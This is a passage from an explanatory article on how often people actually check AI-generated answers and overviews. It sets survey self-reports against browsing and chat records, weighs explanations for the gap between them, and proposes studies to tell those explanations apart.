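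Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent use. Guessing at random among the eight uses would have produced six or seven correct answers. When one of a person's three most frequent uses handed the judgment to the model, the person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for uses that left the judgment to the person. Asking the model to decide was the most common use in the histories but came third in people's own rankings. Asking it to lay out considerations without a verdict was second to last in the histories but second in the rankings.

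A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of human labellers on about 73% of them, so some of the mismatch may come from labelling errors or from people understanding the categories differently. But 92% of participants agreed that the report on their use was accurate, and many were surprised by it. One wrote, "I did not realize how much I guess I rely on the AI".

People in the study also seemed to skip the overview more often over time. Within the same person's history, the odds that a personal question was a request for the model to decide rose by about 24% a year, while the odds that it was a request for a range of options fell by about 19% a year. All 52 people were regular users who turned to AI for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for everyone. The study didn't measure whether they checked the answers or followed the advice.

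### Why the surveys and the records disagree

Part of the gap exists only because the 75% is a share of people and the 1% is a share of visits. In an early draft of Agarwal and Sen's study, people who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, and about 40 of those searches produced an overview. At that rate, someone who opens a cited source for 1% of overviews does so about once every five weeks, and could truthfully say they sometimes check.

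The 13% who say they always check are harder to explain. If they opened a cited source every time and saw as many overviews as everyone else, at least 13% of overviews would get such a click, but both sets of browsing records show a lower rate. However, the survey asked about generative AI in general, and people may check a chatbot's answer about work more carefully than a Google overview about a film. They may also check without clicking on a citation.

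One explanation for the remaining gap is that people check only what matters. *WildClaims* (2025), a study of 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations, estimated that 18% to 51% of them contained factual claims that needed verification, depending on the method, or 32% to 76% with methods that agreed better with human judges. Many conversations therefore contained little that needed checking. The responses also contained about 16 factual claims each on average, so looking up all of them would be impractical.

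If people choose well which answers to check, a low rate of checking may do little harm. That would fit the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely loss. Yazan and colleagues found that some people always check and others never do, which seems to count against the theory, but every question in their experiment was worth the same 10 pence. People who treat six trivia questions alike may still be more likely to check the deposit on a flat than a film's release date.

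People may also check an overview by running a new search, asking a second chatbot, making a phone call or visiting a shop, and a desktop browser extension would miss some of these checks. If people often ran another search to check, one might expect those who saw overviews to search more than those who didn't. In the early draft, they made five more searches on average over the two weeks, but the plausible range runs from 12 fewer to 22 more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People could therefore have run an extra search for about half of their overviews without the experiment detecting it. Those whose overviews were hidden may also have searched more to find the answer itself, which would mask extra checks by the other group.

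There is better evidence that people overstate their checking. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, even people who said they usually check details left many of the errors in place. In the chat-history study, people also remembered themselves as more independent than they were. Neither study compares what people say about checking with a full record of their checks at home, so we don't know how much people exaggerate.

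Finally, people may judge an answer by whether it sounds plausible and sincerely call that a check. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Judging by plausibility takes almost no time and catches absurd mistakes, but it misses errors that look ordinary, such as a commute listed as 40 minutes instead of 25. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only when something looks suspicious may not check the answers whose errors are hardest to spot.

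These explanations are compatible, and each probably holds for some people. They do make different predictions about what a fuller record would contain.

| Explanation | What a fuller record would show |
|---|---|
| People check only what matters | The same person checks answers about money or health much more often than trivia |
| People check by other means | Searches, chats or calls about the same subject soon after the answer |
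| People overstate their checking | People report checks on days when the record contains none |
| People judge by plausibility | People catch absurd errors but miss believable ones, including in answers they say they checked |

To test the first three, researchers could ask volunteers to share browsing and chat histories from all their devices for a few weeks. Soon after a random few of the answers, before the volunteers forget, researchers could ask what was at stake and whether they had checked. Asking after every answer might lead people to check just to have something to report. To test the fourth, researchers would also need to grade the answers, recording which ones contained an error and how believable it was. Even then, the histories wouldn't show when someone spotted a wrong price from memory, so researchers would have to ask what made them doubt it.
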